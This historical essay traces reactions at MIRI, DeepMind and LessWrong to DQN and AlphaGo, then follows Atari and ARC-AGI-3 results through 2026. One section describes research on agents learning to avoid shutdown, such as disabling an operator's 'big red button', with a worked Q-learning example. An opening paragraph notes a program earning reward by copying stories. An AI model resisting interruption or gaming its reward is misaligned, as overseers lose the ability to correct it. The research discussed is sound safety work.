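The idea of training a program to report on its actions also applies to reinforcement learning. If a person rewards a program for good stories but can't tell when one is stolen, the program can earn the same reward by copying a story as by writing its own. Taylor and her colleagues wanted the program to give the person enough information to judge, which would make the reward more accurate. This problem is partly about transparency, which Amodei had thought in 2013 was the crux of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

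MIRI explained in *New paper* (2016) that the new agenda would help most if advanced AI was relatively near and descended fairly directly from current machine learning. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the slides for a talk that August, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed the assumptions that future AI might be substantially similar to existing systems and that AGI might come soon. Assuming that something might happen does not mean expecting it, since people can prepare for an outcome they consider only 20% likely if it would be bad enough.

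MIRI (2016) called the split of its researchers' time between the two agendas the biggest update to its research plans. The new agenda added to the old one more than it replaced it, since half of the researchers' time still went to the old one. MIRI still thought that alignment would be much harder without a theory of reliable reasoning. The research team had also grown considerably since 2014, which made it easier to take on a second line of work.

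### The open letter and the red button

On 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed a letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists all three of DeepMind's founders among the signatories, along with Bostrom and MIRI's Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Musk also signed, and Muehlhauser's *February 2015 Newsletter* reported that Musk had given $10 million for such research.

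This letter was easy to sign and committed its signers to very little. It says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", but doesn't claim that AGI is near or that it could kill everyone. Norvig signed it, although he had reportedly expected people to keep control of advanced AI. The DeepMind founders' signatures still show that they were willing to support safety research in public a year after the sale, when outsiders couldn't see what their ethics board was doing.

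The letter also lists recent AI successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. It doesn't list games, although the first Atari paper was a year old and DeepMind's founders had signed the letter. The drafters may simply have preferred examples with obvious economic value, since they went on to say that small improvements in such technologies had become worth large sums of money.

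DeepMind and MIRI came into closer contact in 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI and was a research associate at MIRI, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The paper considers a learning agent whose human operator must occasionally press "the big red button" to stop it from doing harm. If an interruption reduces the agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button. The paper formally defines what it means for an agent not to learn this, and proves that Q-learning, the method behind DQN, already meets the definition.

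A small example with invented numbers shows why. A robot can stay inside a warehouse and earn 6 points, or go out to the yard and earn nothing at first. Once it is in the yard, it can fetch a package for 10 points or turn back for 0. The operator is worried about rain, and half the time forces the robot to turn back. In Q-learning the target for going out uses the best action available in the yard, whatever the robot really does there:

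target = 0 + 0.99 × max(10, 0) = 9.9

This is more than 6, so the robot still prefers to go out despite the interruptions. A related method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half of its targets are 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and half are 0.99 × 0 = 0, so they average 4.95. That is less than 6, so a Sarsa robot learns to stay inside, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa can easily be made safe. In this example, calculating the target from the action the robot would have taken without the interruption would be enough.

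Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn the value of one way of acting while following another. An interruption is another case in which the agent doesn't take the action it considers best.

This depends on how the designers record the interruption in the robot's memory. If they record that the robot turned back and got 0 points, the estimate for fetching a package stays at 10. But if they record that it tried to fetch the package and got nothing, the estimate falls to an average of 5, and even Q-learning will learn to avoid the yard. The operator also has to let the robot finish sometimes, or it will never learn that the package is worth 10 points.

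DQN uses the same kind of target as Q-learning, but its estimates come from a neural network and may never become accurate, so a proof about ideal Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to it. Q-learning is indifferent to being switched off, but an agent that understood what the button was for and could plan around it might not be. Journalists tended to miss such limits, and MIRI described much of the press coverage as "often hyperbolic" in its June 2016 newsletter.

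The paper still connected the shutdown problem with the algorithms DeepMind used, two subjects that had been mostly separate in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein had described the problem in terms of an ideal agent's preferences, and had mentioned Armstrong's earlier work as a partial solution. By 2016 Armstrong was studying it in an algorithm that DeepMind used. However, the collaboration isn't evidence that the Atari results had changed his mind. He and Orseau also proved a result about ideal agents that no computer could run, which was much closer to MIRI's usual work.

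### What readers said after AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to nil, and in March it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. The networks learned first from a large database of human games and then from games the program played against itself.

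Yudkowsky thought the result was a big deal. In a passage that LessWrong users quoted, he expressed alarm at the more general conclusion that human intelligence isn't very complicated and that "current algorithms are touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it". He wrote that he didn't mean deep learning in particular would be the "Game Over algorithm".

He seems to have changed his opinion of neural networks but kept the idea of intelligence by which he judged them. In October 2013 he had asked whether they had "lost", but in the same conversation he conceded that a vision system which worked the way human vision does would probably be good at many other tasks. By 2016 neural networks had done well at recognising images, at Atari games and at Go, which was roughly the evidence he had said would impress him.

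In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo* (2016), one commenter objected that his argument "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at checkers or chess, people could likewise have claimed that searching through many moves was the foundation of intelligence and that the rest was engineering. Those programs still couldn't play Go well, even though people use the same part of the brain for Go and chess. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, which no neural network could then do.

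The objection works against anyone who relies on Go alone. It is weaker against an argument from several domains, because nobody had used a chess program's search to recognise photographs. Another commenter made this point by comparing networks with the brain, where the circuits for vision closely resemble those for the rest of thinking. The critic replied that running a spreadsheet and a video game on the same laptop circuits doesn't make the two programs alike.

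In one of that year's AlphaGo discussions, a user called cousin_it recalled thinking, on first hearing about "the latest wave of results from neural networks", that Yudkowsky was probably wrong to bet against them. The user asked whether MIRI should therefore rethink its approach to friendliness.

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Soares and Fallenstein had praised in the 2014 agenda, didn't defend the bet. He replied that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage in a race to build AGI, because it had less money than its competitors and had to choose a design that it could predictably make friendly, and that he had therefore opposed its going into AI research at all. But he asked which other approach cousin_it wanted MIRI to consider, since he knew of only one that anybody had developed to some extent. He had expected MIRI to be behind whatever method won, so he didn't think the success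 of neural networks settled what it should do.

None of these people dated their change of view to the Atari results. Yudkowsky was reacting to AlphaGo, but wrote that the particular breakthrough was not what alarmed him. cousin_it referred to a wave of results without naming any. Taylor, writing less than two months after the match with Lee Sedol, cited the progress of "recent years" in deep learning and mentioned neither AlphaGo nor Atari. MIRI's researchers could have been planning the new agenda for months, so its timing doesn't show that AlphaGo prompted it.

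Some readers thought the important evidence was older than DeepMind's papers. One person in the *AlphaGo* thread thought the Go result was no stronger a sign of near-term AI than neural networks' success at image recognition in 2012. A reader who had already taken the 2012 result as such a sign would have seen the Atari program as confirmation at most.

The Atari program came up in that thread only as a comparison. A commenter explaining the mathematics of reinforcement learning noted that Go is in some ways the simpler problem, because both players can see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and a program can wait until the end of the game and then credit every position with the result. DQN had to learn while it was still playing, from screens that didn't always show all the relevant information. Although its learning problem was harder in these respects, the 2013 program had attracted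 far less attention on LessWrong than the Go program.

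## Which readings later AI results supported

Researchers kept improving Atari programs after LessWrong's users moved on to Go, so later results can test some of what people said about DeepMind's original program. A LessWrong user called the 2015 paper a first step towards AGI. Ben Goertzel thought it was good work in a very constrained world, and Paul Christiano asked whether deep learning could go all the way to advanced AI with only modest new theory. One person could consistently hold all of these views. A prediction made with little reason can also come true, so later events don't settle whether these people judged well on the evidence available in 2014.

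### The forecasts for Atari

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers and asked some of them when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The question specifically mentioned Frostbite, one of DQN's worst games. The task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The median answer was a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten.

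In March 2020, DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that scored above the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. This was about a year before the date by which the median researcher had given a 10% chance of the task being feasible. Since the question was about what a laboratory could do within a year, the task may have become feasible as early as 2019.

Katja Grace, who had written the posts for the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, considered on 1 April 2020 whether this settled the question. She thought the task was more likely than not now feasible, but she couldn't tell how good the testers were, and she quickly found higher human scores for a few of the games. DeepMind's paper *Agent57* also acknowledged that the baseline might understate what people can do.

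Grace also pointed out that there were hundreds of Atari games, not 57. But most of the 57 came from a random sample of 50, drawn from 123 games that met basic conditions such as having a single-player mode. She therefore saw little reason to think the remaining games would need a different method. She was less sure what "game-specific knowledge" meant, though she didn't think Agent57 had any.

The forecast is weak evidence about researchers' judgment in general. Only 19 people answered the version of the question that gave a figure for 2021, and 20 others received a second version. Both groups gave a 50% chance by year 10, but one gave a 90% chance by year 15 and the other only a 60% chance by year 20.

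An early success also does not prove that a 10% forecast was wrong. Suppose someone in 2016 had equal trust in a cautious forecaster who said 10% and an optimist who said 50%. Once the task was done in time, the odds should have moved to five to one in the optimist's favour. That is a real shift, but it rests on one question, and Grace wanted to see a few more tasks resolved before reading much into it. AI Impacts noted that another of the survey's forecasts came out about right. The median researcher had given even odds that by 2019 AI could play poker well enough to win the World Series. That year a program beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, although the World Series also includes other kinds of poker.

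Shane Legg, by contrast, had expected progress too early. At the end of 2011 he predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years that could solve simple problems it hadn't met before. In 2019 François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles that test almost exactly this ability. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them, using brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Learned systems did well on them only in late 2024, about five years after Legg's date.

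### How Agent57 got past DQN's failures

The best programs before 2020 beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 of the 57 Atari games, but often learned nothing on the rest. Some of these, like Montezuma's Revenge, can require hundreds of actions before the first reward. Others make it hard to tell which actions earned a reward. In Skiing, for example, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the program gets its reward only at the end of the run.

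For the games with rare rewards, Agent57 pays itself a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't seen:

bonus = novelty in this game × min(max(novelty over all training, 1), 5)

total reward = game reward + β × bonus

Here β sets the weight of the exploration bonus. Suppose the program enters a new room in Montezuma's Revenge, with a novelty of 0.5 for the current game and 3 over all training. The bonus is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so if β is 0.2, the program receives a reward of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 even though the score is still 0. DQN had nothing to learn from in that room. As the room becomes familiar, the bonus shrinks, and the program has a reason to go somewhere else.

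To handle delayed rewards, DeepMind raised the discount factor γ to as much as 0.9999. At that setting, a reward one minute (900 decisions) away keeps 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 91%, of its value, compared with about a ten-thousandth at 0.99. Agent57 learns a policy for each of 32 combinations of β and γ and chooses one at the start of each game, mostly favouring those that have recently earned the most points.

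DeepMind's researchers described the changes they made to handle late rewards as relatively simple. This gives Christiano some support, since it took no new theory of intelligence to succeed at the games where DQN had failed. Agent57's results also cast doubt on the Nature paper's explanation of those failures. Agent57 has no model of the game to plan with, so Montezuma's Revenge seems to have been difficult mainly because of exploration.

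But Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. The scores in the table come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced a more efficient agent called MEME.

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 |
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 |
| Beam Rider | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 |
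| Bowling | 34 | 240 | 262 |
| Boxing | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Agent57's 90 billion frames per game amount to about 47 years of play at 60 frames a second. After its first billion frames, it was scoring about half as much on Beam Rider as DQN had in 2013, though the test conditions may have differed. MEME used 200 million frames, equal to the 38 days of play that DQN had in 2015, so researchers did learn to get far better results from the same amount of play.

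All this improvement was limited to Atari games. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser suggested that the Atari software would make a good test for increasingly general algorithms. In 2020 a program passed the whole test, but it could only play Atari games, one at a time, after long training on each. On this evidence, Goertzel was right that a method could master Atari games without being useful for anything else.

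### From game scores to reasoning models

The systems that people now call general were developed differently, as the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind Chollet's puzzles, outlines in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first step is pretraining, in which a neural network reads a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. This needs no reward, because the text contains the right answer. From 2019 to 2024, developers got steadily better results from pretraining mainly by adding data and computing power, while keeping the same basic network design, the Transformer, introduced in 2017.

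Networks with only this training did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and the newest ones still did in 2026. Scores improved when models began to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting models to do this helped, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first systems to show the benefit clearly on ARC-AGI-1. Developers train such reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. A model might try a programming problem eight times and pass the tests twice. Training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely. The same approach can teach a model when to run a program or use another tool.

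So the later systems kept neural networks that learn from rewards, but a lot had changed around them.

| | DQN | Reasoning models of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for reward training | Random weights | Weights from pretraining on text |
| Source of reward | The game's score | Often an automatic check, such as a program's tests |
| Choice at each step | One of up to 18 joystick actions | The next piece of text, which may be a command to a tool |
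| Range of one trained network | One game | Many kinds of task |
| Way of learning a new game | Millions of frames of training | Reasoning and notes during play |

Pretraining matters so much because it gives the model a better starting point than random moves. In the earlier example of a game that needs 30 suitable moves in a row, random play succeeded about once in 200 trillion attempts. A pretrained model that gets each move right 95% of the time would complete all 30 in about 21% of attempts (0.95³⁰), earning rewards often enough to learn from them.

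The foundation thinks that these models can automate a domain if the pretrained model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check its answers. This is close to SteveG's idea in the 2014 reading group that people could turn real activities into scored games. Stuart Russell's difficulty remains, because somebody still has to define the score. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky had doubted that trial and error could produce AGI without a perfect simulation of the world. Developers got around part of that problem by taking general knowledge from text and using trial and error where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

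The answer to Christiano's question is mixed. More data and computing power greatly improved what one network design could do, as he had thought possible. But pretraining alone stalled on unfamiliar puzzles for five years, so scale wasn't enough. Having models write out their steps was a new idea, but it seems a modest one, and people discovered it by experiment rather than from a theory of reasoning.

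### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, is the closest modern counterpart to the Atari experiments. It consists of small original games on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help, and they use no words or familiar symbols.

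Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

Suppose a level takes a good human player 20 actions and the AI 40. The AI scores (20/40)² = 25% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first. If the AI finishes the first three of five levels at this rate and fails the fourth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10%. A system that scores 0.5% overall may therefore have finished several easy levels slowly, rather than solved one game in 200.

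DQN could hardly make progress on such a test. The foundation stops a system after five times the usual human number of actions, so DQN would have 100 actions on the level that usually takes people 20. While learning each Atari game, DQN chose about 50 million actions, and it received the game's score from the start.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported newer figures on 6 December.

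| Model | When reported | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from a small technology site, so they deserve some caution. A prizewinner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms that the foundation announced its contest results on 4 December but gives no scores for commercial models.

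The two columns differ because of memory. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it may have to work out the same things again. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI had reason to prefer the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra, for which memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Under the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort.

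The standard figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one seems a better measure of what the system can do, since a human player also remembers the previous move. The foundation had reason to be wary of added software, though. In its early tests, software that outside researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. That software contained strategies from people who had seen some of the games, whereas the adapter only preserves the model's own work.

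Difficulty reading grids may also have contributed to the low score in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of five text games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, so the imitations weren't exact, and the public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle and points to the 97.1% result, in which the same model read the same kind of grid without trouble. Either way, these models are nearly the opposite of DQN, which was good at extracting what mattered from a picture but couldn't reason about it.

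Astra turned unfamiliar games into short logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. DQN lacked this sort of model. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the runs with the adapter, because play that efficient would have scored far above 62.7%. Developers could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games between March and September, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. But the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so such training is less likely to explain the whole rise.

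The results revived the 2015 argument about whether success at games is evidence of general intelligence, this time over new games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the moment when AGI arrived. According to Live Science, ARC Prize's organisers replied that a near-perfect score was not proof of AGI, because closed and deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Goertzel had said much the same about Atari. The objection is weaker now because the systems that play these games also write software and do mathematics, while DQN's networks could only play games.

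### What people could have known in 2014

Goertzel's reading had the best support at the time, because DeepMind's papers showed no transfer between games. He also guessed that DeepMind's methods were a moderate-sized fraction of what human-level AI would need. That guess looks good too, although the largest addition so far has been more neural network training on a different kind of data, not the mixture of techniques he was building in OpenCog. One commenter in November 2014 treated machine learning itself as a narrow technology, which was less reasonable.

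The LessWrong user who saw DQN as a first step also had a good reason, since it had learned 44 games that nobody had tuned it for. Later systems don't descend from DQN in any strong sense, though they also contain neural networks trained on rewards. Tesauro's backgammon program had used such a network two decades earlier, and nothing about DQN pointed towards pretraining on text. Reasoning models might have appeared at about the same time even if DeepMind had never worked on video games.

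Legg's 2011 milestone, a machine that could learn many games from perceptual input and transfer its understanding between them, supports the "first step" reading better. DQN met part of this milestone. The models of late 2026 come much closer because a single network can work out a new game on first encounter, though a turn-based grid provides rather little perceptual input.

Some of the sceptics were wrong even on the evidence available at the time. When Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that neural networks had "lost", Jacob Steinhardt corrected him immediately. Bostrom's refusal to rank neural networks above other machine learning techniques is easier to defend, since he probably wrote much of his book before the Atari paper, but later results went against it. Nate Soares of MIRI was partly right when he told a LessWrong commenter, after MIRI's 2014 agenda came out, that AGI would take more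 than deeper networks. Progress did require more than depth. But he also thought that work on the practical systems of the time was unlikely to be relevant later, which looks mistaken now that the leading systems are still networks that learn from examples and rewards.

Participants were already disputing this record in 2016, when cousin_it wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks. Ten more years of results support cousin_it's view, but they don't refute Wei Dai's answer that MIRI was badly placed to win a race to build AGI, whichever method was ahead. They count more strongly against the critic who told Yudkowsky that no neural network could learn from a single example or cope with a changing world. That was a fair description in 2016, but Astra later learned most of the foundation's games in fewer moves than people did.

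Christiano claimed the least, since he only asked a question, and the evidence available in 2014 couldn't have justified a confident yes. He also warned that it might be hard to see the end until people reached it. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still reported that leading systems scored below 1% on its games, and less than five months later one of them scored 62.7%.
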